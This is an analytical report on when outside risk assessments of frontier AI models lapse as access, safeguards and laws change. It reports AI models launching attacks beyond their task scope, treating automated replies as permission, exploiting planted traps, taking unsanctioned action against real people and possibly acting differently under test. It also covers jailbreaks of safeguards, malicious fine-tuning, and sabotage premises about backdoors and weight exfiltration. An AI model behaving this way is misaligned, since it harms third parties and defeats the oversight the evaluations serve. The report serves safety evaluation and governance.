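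| GPT-5.6 Sol from preview to public | Planned, with more testing of safeguards in between | Apparently, though OpenAI may have adjusted the safeguards |
| Astra's advanced cyber functions to Daybreak Red customers | Planned, with new safeguards | No, a specially trained version |
| Deep research from ChatGPT to the programming interface | No published reassessment of the risk behind the limit | Not applicable, since the premise was OpenAI's own |
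| Mythos Preview to unauthorised users | Loss of control, on a system that Anthropic runs | Apparently |
| LLaMA to anyone who wanted it | Permanent loss of control | Not applicable, since the published tests were Meta's own |

It is less clear whether the extension of Project Glasswing to 150 more organisations counts as widening access after an evaluation. Anthropic said it added partners periodically, and it did not mention a new assessment in its brief announcement of the expansion. The new partners presumably went through the same vetting as the old ones, so the expansion may not have needed a new assessment, unless the original conclusion depended on there being very few partners.

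The outside evaluators' published conclusions about Mythos Preview and Sol did not depend on access to the models being limited. AISI and METR mostly reported what the models could do, so wider access alone does not make those findings outdated. The developers made the arguments that relied on who had access, and they decided when to change that access. As a result, outsiders have rarely judged whether a model is safe enough for the people about to get it, which is what most people would want to know about a release.

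Wider access alone does not show that the danger has grown. The public got Fable 5 with safeguards that Mythos 5 lacks, and many of the new users of restricted models are defenders. OpenAI says its researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 serious flaws in Firefox, and that it reported 304 critical findings to Linux developers, with proposed fixes. A somewhat larger group of users could make everyone safer if more defenders find and repair such flaws before attackers find them. But each new customer is another possible source of leaks, and some software owners are slow to install fixes.

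A changed plan also doesn't show that a developer was dishonest. Both companies announced plans to expand access and gave plausible reasons for doing it in stages. Anthropic wanted defenders to benefit first and needed time to improve its safeguards. OpenAI cited the government's request and said that tests against a threshold can't capture every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools. A small first release lets a company discover some of those uses while it can still respond easily.

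Some limits on access reflect a shortage of computing capacity and have little to do with safety. Anthropic added Fable 5 to its subscription plans in stages because it expected high demand and had limited capacity. OpenAI likewise planned to offer an especially fast version of Sol only to selected customers until it had more capacity. Companies may lift such limits once they have more capacity, so evaluators who treat them as safeguards may be relying on something temporary.

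Evaluators should ask why a developer is limiting access, as well as who has it. If the developer is waiting for better safeguards, the limit should last until somebody has tested them, though commercial pressure may tempt the company to decide early that they are good enough. The government can lift a limit it requested, or impose a new one overnight, and the developer may not know when. If the developer has already promised a general release within weeks, evaluators would do better to assess the public release from the start.

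## Do the safeguards in use match those the evaluator was told about?

When a developer opens a capable model to the public, it usually relies on safeguards to keep the risk down. An outside finding about that risk then depends on which safeguards were running during the test, and on whether customers get the same ones. Evaluators may test a model in four conditions:

| What the evaluator tests | What the result can support | What it leaves open |
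|---|---|---|
| The model without safeguards | What the model can do, or tends to do, when nothing stops it | How often this would happen in a protected product |
| A pre-release version of the safeguards | Whether that version had weaknesses, and how much work it took to find them | Whether the developer fixed them |
| The final configuration | How well the safeguards worked at launch against attackers no better than the testers | Whether every customer gets them, and for how long |
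| The live service after release | How well they work on that day, for the kind of account the tester used | Other accounts and later dates |

The later conditions are closer to what customers get but leave less time to act. Attackers may already be using a weakness that a tester finds in the live service. Testing from ordinary accounts can also give misleading results. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company may move an account that looks risky to stricter settings. A tester who kept attacking from one account might therefore face tougher safeguards than a new attacker would.

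"Without safeguards" can also mean several things. An evaluator may switch off the classifiers but leave the model's trained refusals in place. On one biology test, Astra scored 48%, or 63% after OpenAI adjusted for refusals. The developer can instead supply a "helpful-only" version, trained not to refuse, or train a version specifically to do harm.

### Astra with its classifiers off

AISI's September 2026 report on GPT-6 Astra is an example of the first condition. AISI tested the model before its public release, with the cyber classifiers off. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed an attack on targets outside the scope of its task 29.2% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 6.3% of the time, and GPT-5.5 never did. The test ran in a simulation, so the attacks touched no live systems.

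AISI then rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, but Astra still occasionally completed an attack. It often asked for permission first and got an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. Astra sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

The 29.2% is a share of runs in a scenario that AISI built to look for attacks by Astra. AISI deliberately left out the classifiers, although OpenAI designed its standard safeguards to block this behaviour. Most customers also never give the model a hacking task, so the figure is not the chance that Astra will attack somebody when a customer uses it. AISI considered the main limitation to be that Astra may have noticed signs of a simulation and behaved differently as a result. This could have made the figure too high or too low.

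Estimating a rate for the public service requires knowing how often customers put Astra in a comparable situation and what share of attempts the safeguards stop. If one task in 100,000 were comparable, the safeguards stopped 99% of attempts, and Astra behaved as it did in the simulation, it would complete about three such attacks per 100 million tasks. The one-in-100,000 and 99% figures are invented, and the real ones could easily differ by a factor of a hundred.

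The test does support a comparison between models. Under the same conditions, Astra completed these attacks more than four times as often as Sol. But OpenAI considers Astra better aligned, and one of its tests supports that view. In that test, which also ran without production cyber safeguards, Sol tried to exploit a planted trap in 59.6% of cases, and Astra never did. Because both tests lacked these safeguards, their absence can't explain why the tests rank the models in opposite orders. The scenarios differed, and the models may also differ in their ability to recognise a test. Neither result should be treated as a general measure of how the models behave.

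A test without safeguards does not give an upper limit on capability either. In December 2026, AISI reported on attempts to take over a hardened, simulated company network. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 completed runs, according to Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. AISI had turned off the safeguards and had no security staff responding to the attack, and a setup error gave the models a better starting position than intended. But AISI noted that better software around the model, a bigger budget or human help could improve the results, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

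GPT-6.2 Astra had been on general sale for about two weeks by then, so readers could easily have assumed the result applied to the product. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports OpenAI's reply that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the released model had stricter safeguards. That is a fair point about the test conditions, but it doesn't show how well the stricter safeguards work.

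Testing without safeguards can itself be dangerous. AISI's *Incident Report* describes an evaluation in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations after AISI had given them internet access and disabled some safety filters. OpenAI says that two of the 19 events involved GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involved another developer's models. This is apparently the incident that Moody described as agents evading containment, but Mobile Europe quotes AISI as saying that no model escaped its test environment, because AISI had intentionally allowed internet access. AISI ran the later network tests without internet access.

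### Did anyone check the fix?

In the second condition, the evaluator attacks safeguards that the developer is still working on. This is useful because the developer can fix what the evaluator finds, but each fix makes the test less representative of the product.

With GPT-5.5, AISI's universal jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had supplied, including in longer tasks where the model acted as an agent. OpenAI later changed the safeguards, but AISI couldn't check the changes because the version it received had a configuration problem, according to OpenAI's system card for the model. A working copy and a few more days might have been enough for AISI to check them.

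OpenAI's assurance about the launch version covers only jailbreaks "from these campaigns", meaning the ones that other outside testers had found. OpenAI doesn't say in the card whether anyone tried AISI's jailbreak again, though it may well have done so itself. Even then, a failed repeat would only show that this particular jailbreak no longer worked, and an attacker could try variations on it.

OpenAI tested Astra against old cyber jailbreaks and systematic variations on them, and none produced a working exploit on OpenAI's benchmark. Searches for new techniques found more jailbreaks. OpenAI added protections against these and was still testing those protections when it published the card. Fixes added just before a launch will often be the least tested.

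Four private firms also attacked Astra's safeguards, and none found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria. They used a testing interface that showed how different layers of the safeguards had responded. An ordinary attacker wouldn't get this feedback, so the firms' failure is stronger evidence that the safeguards work than failure after the same effort through the normal product would be. The evidence is still limited to attackers of roughly the firms' skill and patience.

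SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, measured Astra's biological abilities with the classifiers off, then tested a safeguarded configuration separately. The safeguarded version refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Readers need the refusal rate to know how often the safeguards would stop Astra, and they need the results with the classifiers off to know what Astra could do and judge how much the remaining 17.1% might matter.

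### Different safeguards for different users

Even a perfect test of the final configuration may apply to only some customers. OpenAI, for example, gives most Astra users a standard set of cyber safeguards and applies stricter limits to accounts it considers high-risk. Vetted security workers can get looser limits through the Daybreak Blue programme, and approved life-science organisations can get help with some sensitive biological work that other users can't.

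A model's results can differ greatly depending on which safeguards are in use. In the card of 3 September 2026, OpenAI reported that Astra completed 2.4% of requests for a proof-of-concept exploit with the standard safeguards and 92% with Daybreak Blue. Such an exploit demonstrates that an attacker could use a software flaw. An evaluator who reported only the first figure would be right about most customers but would greatly understate what somebody could do with a stolen Daybreak account. OpenAI requires individual Daybreak Blue users to turn on extra account security, presumably because of this risk.

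Daybreak Blue leaves some limits in place. Astra fully completed only 3.5% of requests in another test, which covered a wider range of advanced cyber work. An evaluator therefore learns very little from the phrase "vetted users have reduced safeguards" without a list of what those users can do.

Business customers may get different monitoring depending on how they connect to the model. OpenAI has a system that checks Astra's reasoning and actions for signs that the model is exceeding the user's instructions, and it can pause or end a conversation. Some requests through one of OpenAI's programming interfaces carry no link to earlier ones. The system still monitors these requests and can send an alert, but it can't join them into a complete record or automatically pause the work. OpenAI doesn't apply the system to an older interface, where the model can't reason and use tools at the same time.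 It is true that OpenAI monitors customers' use, but an evaluator told only that might assume the company can always intervene.

### When the blocking changes

Developers have good reasons to loosen safeguards after a launch. Astra's safeguarded configuration wrongly refused 4.7% of SecureBio's harmless requests, compared with 1% for Sol. Refusals at that rate would annoy a biologist who uses the model every day.

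OpenAI loosened its safeguards for some users of GPT-5.5. When it released the model in April 2026, it restricted large-scale searches for software flaws to members of its trusted-access programme. It then offered vetted defenders of critical infrastructure a variant called GPT-5.5-Cyber, which refuses far fewer requests, according to The Decoder. An evaluator's finding about the standard GPT-5.5 safeguards could still be correct for the public but would not cover users of GPT-5.5-Cyber.

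Changes to safeguards for the general public are harder to trace. The change log of Astra's system card has six entries for September 2026, on subjects such as revised test results and new models. None records a change to the settings that decide what the misuse classifiers block. The settings may still have changed, because OpenAI says its enforcement thresholds vary between products and will continue to evolve. The last entry adds "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra, so within four weeks of Astra's release the model was also in a new kind of product.

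A new model can also have looser limits. OpenAI adjusted GPT-5.5's training to reduce unnecessary refusals. On difficult cyber requests drawn partly from real use, the model followed OpenAI's policy 92.8% of the time, down from 96.4% for GPT-5.4 Thinking, so the share of responses that broke the policy doubled. OpenAI doesn't say that the effort to reduce refusals caused this, and the score on artificial requests barely changed. Classifiers outside the model may have blocked many of the additional violations.

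Risk depends on how many attempts at misuse get past the safeguards. If safeguards stop 99% of attempts and the developer relaxes them until they stop 98%, twice as many get through. An evaluator who hears that the safeguards have become "slightly less strict" should ask how many more attempts now get through.

### Assuming that the safeguards will fail

An evaluator can avoid many of these problems by assuming that the safeguards won't work. This assumption has some basis. According to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (December 2025), AISI could still find some way around the protections of every system it had tested. However, the time its testers needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations.

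The assumption suits open-weight models best, because anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without the developer's classifiers and train away its refusals. In October 2026, the AI Security Institute reported that removing dangerous material from the training data of open-weight protein models was an effective safeguard, but that further training could potentially undo it.

OpenAI faced this problem in August 2025 with its open-weight gpt-oss models. Its paper, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), argues that earlier evaluations of open-weight models had a key flaw: they studied only the version the developer released. OpenAI instead tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as possible, a method it called malicious fine-tuning. According to the paper's abstract, it trained one version on tasks related to creating biological threats, with web browser access, and another on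 hacking exercises. It then compared both versions with other open and closed models.

According to Papernotes' summary of *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, gpt-oss did not outperform o3, a closed OpenAI model, even after this training. This is reassuring only if o3 was acceptably safe without safeguards, since people who downloaded gpt-oss would face none.

METR (2025) published its review of the method that October. OpenAI had first shown METR and other reviewers an early draft, details of the training data, and results from applying the method to a different model, o4-mini. METR made 17 recommendations, including six urgent ones, and OpenAI ran its experiments on gpt-oss-120b in light of the reviewers' advice. OpenAI counted nine of METR's recommendations as adopted. METR's table adds up to eight, perhaps because it leaves out one that METR considered only partly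 addressed.

The review improved the tests. For example, METR asked for more checks on ProtocolQA, a biology test that seemed especially important because o3 had already passed the expert baseline on the other three. An earlier version had overestimated performance, and OpenAI reran all the models on a corrected one.

OpenAI only partly addressed the recommendation to give clear criteria for rating a model "High", the level of capability at which its Preparedness Framework requires stronger safeguards. It told METR that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but didn't share them or explain its reasoning. Readers can therefore see how well the fine-tuned model did, but not how well it would have had to do for OpenAI to rate it "High".

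OpenAI also kept the review narrow. It asked for suggestions about eliciting or testing dangerous capabilities that OpenAI could carry out within 14 business days. METR did not judge whether OpenAI should release the weights. OpenAI did not ask it to consider attackers with more resources than the threat model allowed, or a biology start-up that retrained the model heavily and then published the result. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement and submitted its post to OpenAI for approval. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a comparison between drafts, but it did not change its conclusions.

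The main strength of malicious fine-tuning is that the result doesn't depend on the developer's promise to keep safeguards in place. A finding that even the maliciously trained model lacked a dangerous ability would hold if the developer later loosened a classifier or a thief published the weights. But the finding does depend on how well the developer did the training, because an attacker with better data or newer tools might get more out of the same model.

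Assuming that safeguards stop nothing can greatly overstate the risk from a well-protected service, though. In the formula for misuse, the estimate is 20 times too high if the safeguards stop 95% of attempts, and 1,000 times too high if they stop 99.9%. A rule that judged every model this way might keep Astra from the public even if its safeguards worked very well, and defenders would lose a useful tool. Evaluators could instead publish two risk estimates, one with the tested safeguards and one without any. If only the first is acceptable, the safeguards are a critical premise, and the evaluator needs to know when they change.

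## What must a developer do when deployment changes after an assessment?

Suppose an outside evaluator rates a model's risk as low because only 50 vetted organisations will have access to it. Six months later, the developer offers the model to the public with its weights unchanged. If each organisation had 100 users, access could grow from 5,000 people to 50 million, as in the earlier misuse example.

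The European Union's rules would probably require the developer to reassess the model. American state laws mostly wouldn't, because they require a new report only when a developer deploys a new or substantially modified model. None of these rules explicitly requires the developer to tell the original evaluator about the change.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. Developers have to evaluate these models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The duties cover risks from both the development and use of a model, but the Act doesn't specify when a developer has to repeat an assessment.

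A Code of Practice fills in the details of the Act's duties. The Code is voluntary, and developers can show that they comply with the Act in other ways, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, while Meta declined. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's duties by requesting information, getting access to models and ordering recalls. It can also impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company that didn't sign the Code would still have to satisfy the Commission that its own approach was adequate.

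The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part of the Code that covers systemic risk. That part requires a developer to complete a full risk assessment before it first puts a model on the EU market, and to give the Commission's AI Office a Model Report explaining why the risk is acceptable. In the example, what the developer must do depends largely on whether any of the 50 organisations are in the EU. If none are, the public release may be the model's first appearance on that market, in which case the developer must complete the full assessment before the release. If some are, the developer probably did the assessment six months earlier and now has to decide whether to update it.

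A developer must update the Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification for accepting the risk has been "materially undermined". The Code's examples include a material change in how people use the model and the occurrence of a condition the developer listed in the original report. That report must describe the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold, so a developer that relied on vetting should have listed wider access as one of them.

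Other provisions support the same reading. The Code counts a model's release strategy and number of users among the possible sources of risk, and gives limiting access to vetted users as an example of a safety mitigation. Under the Code, then, a developer that drops the limit has removed a safeguard, even if it hasn't changed the model.

The update probably has to come before the release, though this is less clear. A developer that deliberately changes a model must finish the new assessment before putting the change on the market. In other cases, it only has to update the report within a reasonable time after learning of the problem. A developer could argue that offering the same weights to more people doesn't change the model, but the Code recognises versions of a model that differ only in their safeguards, and it tells developers to interpret its terms according to their purpose. It also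 allows them to make a model available only if they have judged the risk acceptable. An estimate of the risk from releasing a model to 50 organisations can't support that judgement for a public release.

The Code also requires developers to update the report on their most capable models at least every six months, unless the model's capabilities, propensities (tendencies to behave in certain ways) and affordances have stayed the same. This rule might not help when deployment changes, because a developer that opens a model to everyone without changing its weights or tools could claim the exemption.

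Another exemption covers models that are "similarly safe or safer" than one the developer has already assessed. The version for 50 organisations could serve as the comparison, and the public version would match its benchmark scores. But the exemption also requires that no known difference in safeguards could materially increase the risk. The public version should fail that requirement unless its new safeguards make up for the loss of vetting.

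The Code lets the developer reuse the parts of an assessment that are still appropriate. Tests of what the unprotected model can do would mostly remain useful after six months, unless new tools or techniques had made the model more capable. The developer would need a new estimate of misuse and tests of any safeguards that had replaced vetting. The Code requires more thorough testing of safeguards the more the decision to accept the risk depends on them.

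A full assessment normally includes tests by independent outside evaluators. The developer can skip them if the model qualifies as similarly safe, or if the developer searched early for evaluators and found none who were qualified. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, twice as long as METR had with Opus 5.5. But a developer that reuses its old capability tests might argue that it can reuse the outside tests too.

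The Code also requires developers to include available reports from outside evaluators in the Model Report, subject to confidentiality. An updated Model Report could therefore include an old finding whose evaluators don't know that one of their premises is no longer true. After release, developers must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. Outsiders could then test the model again, but the original evaluator might not be among them.

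The developer must send the AI Office each updated Model Report within five business days of its approval, normally without redactions and with a log explaining the changes. The public might see only a summary, which the developer has to publish only if doing so is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

Under the Code, a developer that loosens a classifier enough to undermine its justification must update the Model Report, probably before customers get the looser version. Internal use is harder to track because developers don't owe the AI Office a Model Report until a model goes on the market. They must still assess risk throughout the model's life and stop using it if the risk is unacceptable.

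A developer may also have to revisit its own justification if a similar model at another company is involved in a serious incident, or even a near miss. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face could have required OpenAI's competitors to do this.

Under the Code, developers remain free to change their plans, and what they tell the AI Office about future business is subject to change. A developer doesn't break the Code by widening access earlier than it expected, but it must address how this affects its risk assessment.

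### California

California's *SB 53* (2025), which has applied since January 2026, requires developers to publish a transparency report by the time they deploy a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. National Law Review lists this among the duties already in effect. The law covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (basic calculations), though most duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Large developers must include in the report summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

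Under SB 53, deploying a model means making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. The release to 50 organisations would normally count as deployment, so the developer would have published its transparency report then. The developer could therefore release the model to the public six months later without publishing another report, because the model would no longer be new and unchanged weights don't naturally count as a modified version.

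If the 50 organisations got the model mainly to evaluate it, SB 53 doesn't treat that as deployment, so the transparency report would instead be due when the model went public. Oddly, the public would get a better-timed report after a preview for testing than after one for ordinary use.

SB 53 requires each large developer to publish a framework, its policy for managing catastrophic risk, that describes how it decides when a modification is substantial enough to require a report. The law doesn't define a substantial modification, so a company could promise in its framework to treat a move from vetted users to the public as if it were one. The company would then have to keep that promise, because the state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation from large developers that don't follow their own frameworks. But a company could also choose a definition that considers only further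 training.

A company that later narrows its definition may have to explain the change. Large developers must publish any "material modification" to their framework within 30 days, along with a justification. But the act doesn't define "material modification" either, as DLA Piper (2025) points out, so the company makes the first judgement about whether its new definition counts as one.

For internal use, SB 53 relies mostly on scheduled reports. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule. These summaries are exempt from public records requests. A developer's framework must also describe how it reviews risk assessments and safeguards before deciding to use a model extensively inside the company. But the act doesn't require an immediate report if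 staff suddenly start using a model much more or give it new permissions.

The reporting rule also may not cover a weakened safeguard, because a developer can loosen a classifier that runs alongside a model without modifying the model itself. The developer might still violate its own framework if the framework required the stronger classifier.

The ban on false statements may matter more to outside evaluators. Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage it. The ban isn't expressly limited to public statements, so it might cover answers to a questionnaire like the ones OpenAI gave METR. It exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. This exemption would probably cover a company that sincerely planned to limit a model to 50 organisations and later changed its mind,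 but probably not one that, after releasing the model publicly, knowingly told an evaluator the limit was still in place.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed the final amendment in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. As in California, developers must publish a transparency report when they deploy a new or substantially modified frontier model, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* shows that frameworks must also cover when a modification is substantial enough to require disclosure. The 50-organisation example would therefore probably have the same result in New York.

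IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* describes a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services that can make rules to implement the act. The office might try to clarify when a change in access requires a report. A developer could object that the office cannot, by rule, treat a model as modified when its weights have not changed.

The New York law also leaves out companies that only host a model or build products on someone else's. If one of the 50 organisations built a public chatbot on the model with the developer's permission, the organisation wouldn't owe a transparency report. The developer might not owe one either, since it hadn't released or modified anything.

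Illinois went further on outside checks, but the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has the same gap as California's law because it uses the same wording about new and substantially modified models. Governor JB Pritzker signed the act, SB 315, on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026), and its listed effective date is 1 January 2027 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). In the version the Senate passed, the duty to publish a framework starts only in 2028, and LegiScan's history shows no later amendments.

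From 2028, Illinois will also require large developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year. Neither California nor New York required such audits when Illinois passed its law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). California has its own 2026 laws on outside assessment of AI, SB 813 and AB 1405.

The Illinois auditor will get unredacted documents and report on whether the company has substantially complied with the law. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. Because the law also bans false statements about risk, the auditor could compare what the company told an evaluator about access with what actually happened. The penalty for a false statement or a missed audit is up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

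A compliance audit is still different from a new risk assessment. In the 50-organisation example, the auditor might correctly find that the company had broken no rule, without deciding whether the evaluator's "low" rating still made sense. The next audit might also be eleven months away if the company opened the model to the public a month after the last one.

From 2027, Illinois will require large developers to file a disclosure statement with the state and renew it whenever the information materially changes. The statement lists the company's owners, addresses and contact people. A company might therefore have to tell the state about a new head office but not about a much more important change, such as giving millions of people access to a restricted model.

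### What the companies require of themselves

Company policies can cover changes that the laws miss. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework comes closest to covering the example. The April 2025 version covers a significant change in how OpenAI deploys an existing model if an earlier report on the model's capabilities or safeguards no longer reasonably applies. OpenAI's examples are releasing the weights, letting customers fine-tune the model and adding significant new features.

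Wider access isn't on that list, but it fits the rule if the earlier safeguards report relied on trusting the 50 organisations. OpenAI would then need a new argument that the public release was safe. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, would review it and advise the company's leadership, who make the decision. The rule also applies if OpenAI loosens a safeguard so much that the earlier report no longer holds. The framework also covers internal use of significant agents that are substantially more capable than their predecessors, even if customers never get them.

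Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy relies more on regular reporting. Anthropic publishes a general risk report every three to six months. It also commits to discussing the risks when it releases a model significantly more capable than those in the latest report. In the example, the model is no more capable than before, so this commitment wouldn't apply. The next regular report should take the public release into account, but might come out months later.

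Anthropic's policy didn't require the limits on Mythos Preview, so the company could presumably have lifted them without breaking it, although it might well have chosen to do a new assessment first. The regular reports also cover internal use and safeguards, so a change in either might go unexamined until the next report. Anthropic has let METR review parts of these reports, which gives an outsider a chance to notice that a premise has changed.

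The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework requires a safety case before the external launch of a model that has reached one of the company's "critical capability levels". For levels involving advanced AI research, the requirement also covers large-scale internal use. A public launch would presumably be reviewed. If the release to 50 organisations had already been reviewed, Google DeepMind would have to decide whether the existing safety case still held without vetting. The same question would arise if a safeguard were weakened.

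All three policies leave the main decision to the company. This is partly sensible, because the company knows its safeguards best and can react within days. But a reassessment might delay a profitable launch, so the company also has a reason to conclude that the old assessment is still good enough. California law provides a limited check by requiring large developers to do what they promise in their published frameworks.

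### The example under each rule

The table shows what would probably happen if the 50 organisations had been using the model for ordinary work and some of them were in the EU.

| Rule | Status | Does the public release require a new assessment or report? | Who first decides? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary, but the Commission has enforced the underlying Act since August 2026 | Probably, because use has changed and vetting has ended | The developer, though the AI Office can question its decision |
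| California SB 53 | In force | Probably not | The developer, under its own framework |
| New York RAISE Act | In effect from 1 January 2027 | Probably not, unless new rules provide otherwise | The developer |
| Illinois SB 315 | In effect from 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 | Probably not, though a later audit might examine the release | The developer |
| OpenAI's framework | Company policy | Yes, if the earlier safeguards report relied on vetting | OpenAI |
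| Anthropic's policy | Company policy | Not immediately, but the next risk report should cover it | Anthropic |
| Google DeepMind's framework | Company policy | Probably, if the model has reached a critical capability level | Google DeepMind |

The state laws' focus on modified models makes sense for findings about capability, since a model with unchanged weights usually has much the same abilities, but less sense for findings about misuse, which also depend on who has access.

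Legislators could add a large expansion of access to the list of changes that require a new report. They would need a threshold, because a report for every new customer would waste time. The threshold should compare current access with access at the last assessment, so that developers can't stay below it by expanding in small steps. Otherwise, a developer could go from 5,000 users to 50 million in about 13 doublings, each of which might fall below the threshold. The EU Code already makes roughly this kind of comparison, since its test is whether the original justification still holds.

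An evaluator that wants to be told about changes would do best to require notice of them in its agreement with the developer. This matters most for changes that developers rarely announce, such as a looser classifier or new permissions for an internal agent.

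## Should a finding lapse when its premises change?

Suppose an evaluator finds that the risk of misuse is low if the developer limits access to a model. The developer then opens the model to everyone. The evaluator's finding is still true, but it no longer supports the claim that the risk is low, because access is no longer limited.

The evaluator's finding no longer helps to settle whether the risk is high. The risk may still be low, because the developer may have added good safeguards before the public release, or the model may be less useful to attackers than feared.

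A finding like this has lapsed, meaning that it no longer counts as support for current safety, though nobody has shown it to be false. Refuting it would require evidence against the finding itself, for example that the vetted users were misusing the model far more often than the evaluator had thought possible. An evaluator withdraws a finding by deciding to no longer endorse it, perhaps after discovering a mistake in its tests.

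Readers can still cite a lapsed finding as a description of the limited release, but they shouldn't cite a refuted one at all. A lapsed finding also supports the conclusion again if the developer restores the old limit and nothing else has changed.

Some premises are false from the start. A small group reportedly began using Mythos Preview without permission on launch day, so a finding that only vetted partners had the model would never have been accurate. In a case like this, an evaluator should correct the finding, not just call it out of date.

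### Four possible rules

Under the strictest rule, automatic lapse, a finding stops counting as soon as any critical premise becomes false. METR came close to this with GPT-5, when it limited its finding to further development without important new affordances. The main argument for automatic lapse is that a developer shouldn't keep the benefit of a "low risk" finding after removing the reason for it. But premises change often, and many of the changes are harmless. If findings lapsed every few weeks, readers would learn to ignore the lapse notices, and developers would have less reason to invite evaluators.

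A fixed expiry date, like the six-month limit METR put on its GPT-5.1-Codex-Max forecast, is simpler. Anyone can check a date without the developer's help, and it protects readers against unnoticed changes and unstated premises. But the date will usually be too late or too early. If the developer opens the model to the public after a week, a six-month finding misleads readers for most of that time. If nothing changes, the evaluator has to repeat work that was still valid.

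Under the third rule, the evaluator names certain changes in advance, and any of them triggers a review. Buhl and colleagues favour this for safety cases, which they want developers to update when a named change occurs, such as wider access. This focuses effort on the changes most likely to matter. But it misses any change the list's writers did not think of, and it relies on somebody, normally the developer, to report that a trigger has occurred.

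The most permissive rule is that a finding stays valid until new evidence shows that the risk is higher. None of the published evaluations contains an argument for this rule, but developers are free to follow it under state laws that require no new report when access widens. Its defenders could reasonably argue that reassessments are expensive, that most changes don't matter, and that a careful finding shouldn't be set aside merely because the risk might have risen.

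This argument works best for frequent, mild harms, because evidence of a mistake will arrive quickly. It works badly for rare catastrophes. If wider access added an expected 0.1 attacks per year, the first extra attack would take ten years on average to happen.

The effect of the permissive rule depends on what counts as new evidence. An evaluator might calculate that risk is proportional to the number of users, then learn that there are now 100 times as many. If that counts as new evidence, the rule requires a review in nearly the same cases as a good list of triggers. If only incidents and test results count, evaluators who follow the rule must ignore something they know about the risk.

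### Anthropic's list of conditions

A report on Claude Opus 4 that Anthropic (2025) finished in October gives a detailed example of named triggers. It concerns sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. The report was a trial run for safety arguments the company expected to need for more capable models.

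Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) explain that they called *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* a "risk report" because they were describing the risk as it stood in the summer of 2025, not claiming to have met a target set in advance. Such a description doesn't become false with time, but readers need some way to tell how long they can use it as evidence about the present.

Anthropic provided this in a section on the report's scope of applicability. It lists thirteen "load-bearing" claims, each with an example of something that would call the claim into doubt. Seven are about the models or the tests, for instance that no single release is a dramatic jump in capability. The other six are about use and safeguards:

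| Premise | Example of what would call it into doubt |
|---|---|
| Many forms of monitoring show what the model is doing | Fewer than 25 technical staff have any meaningful view of a new model's behaviour in a setting where sabotage is possible |
| People take part in all critical safety and security research | Models do nearly all the important work in one such area, and no expert routinely reviews it closely enough |
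| Security measures make it hard to plant and use a backdoor in Anthropic's software | A model of similar ability turns out to be able to plant one |
| Security measures make it hard for a model to copy out its weights | A model of similar ability turns out to be able to do so |
| No major government relies heavily on Claude for high-stakes decisions | Credible reports that a major government with access to Claude relies on any language model in this way |
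| No other major AI developer uses Claude at scale | Anthropic learns that one does, and can't or doesn't stop it |

Anthropic wrote that these triggers would "potentially undermine" a claim if nobody had investigated further, so they don't cause an automatic lapse. The response depends on the size of the change. Anthropic would exempt a small patch that used less than 5% of the original fine-tuning compute and was unlikely to change the model's behaviour. A newly fine-tuned model might need only some of the tests repeated. A model whose reasoning had improved by much more than three months' worth of progress would need a full revision of the report and a new approval.

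METR (2025), in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, agreed that the risk from Opus 4 was low and that it would also be low for other models within this scope. It found no significant problem with Anthropic's reasoning about the scope. But it thought Anthropic's report should have made clearer which evidence was critical, meaning that the conclusion would change if that evidence were wrong. The report does not rank its thirteen claims, so readers have to guess which failures would matter most.

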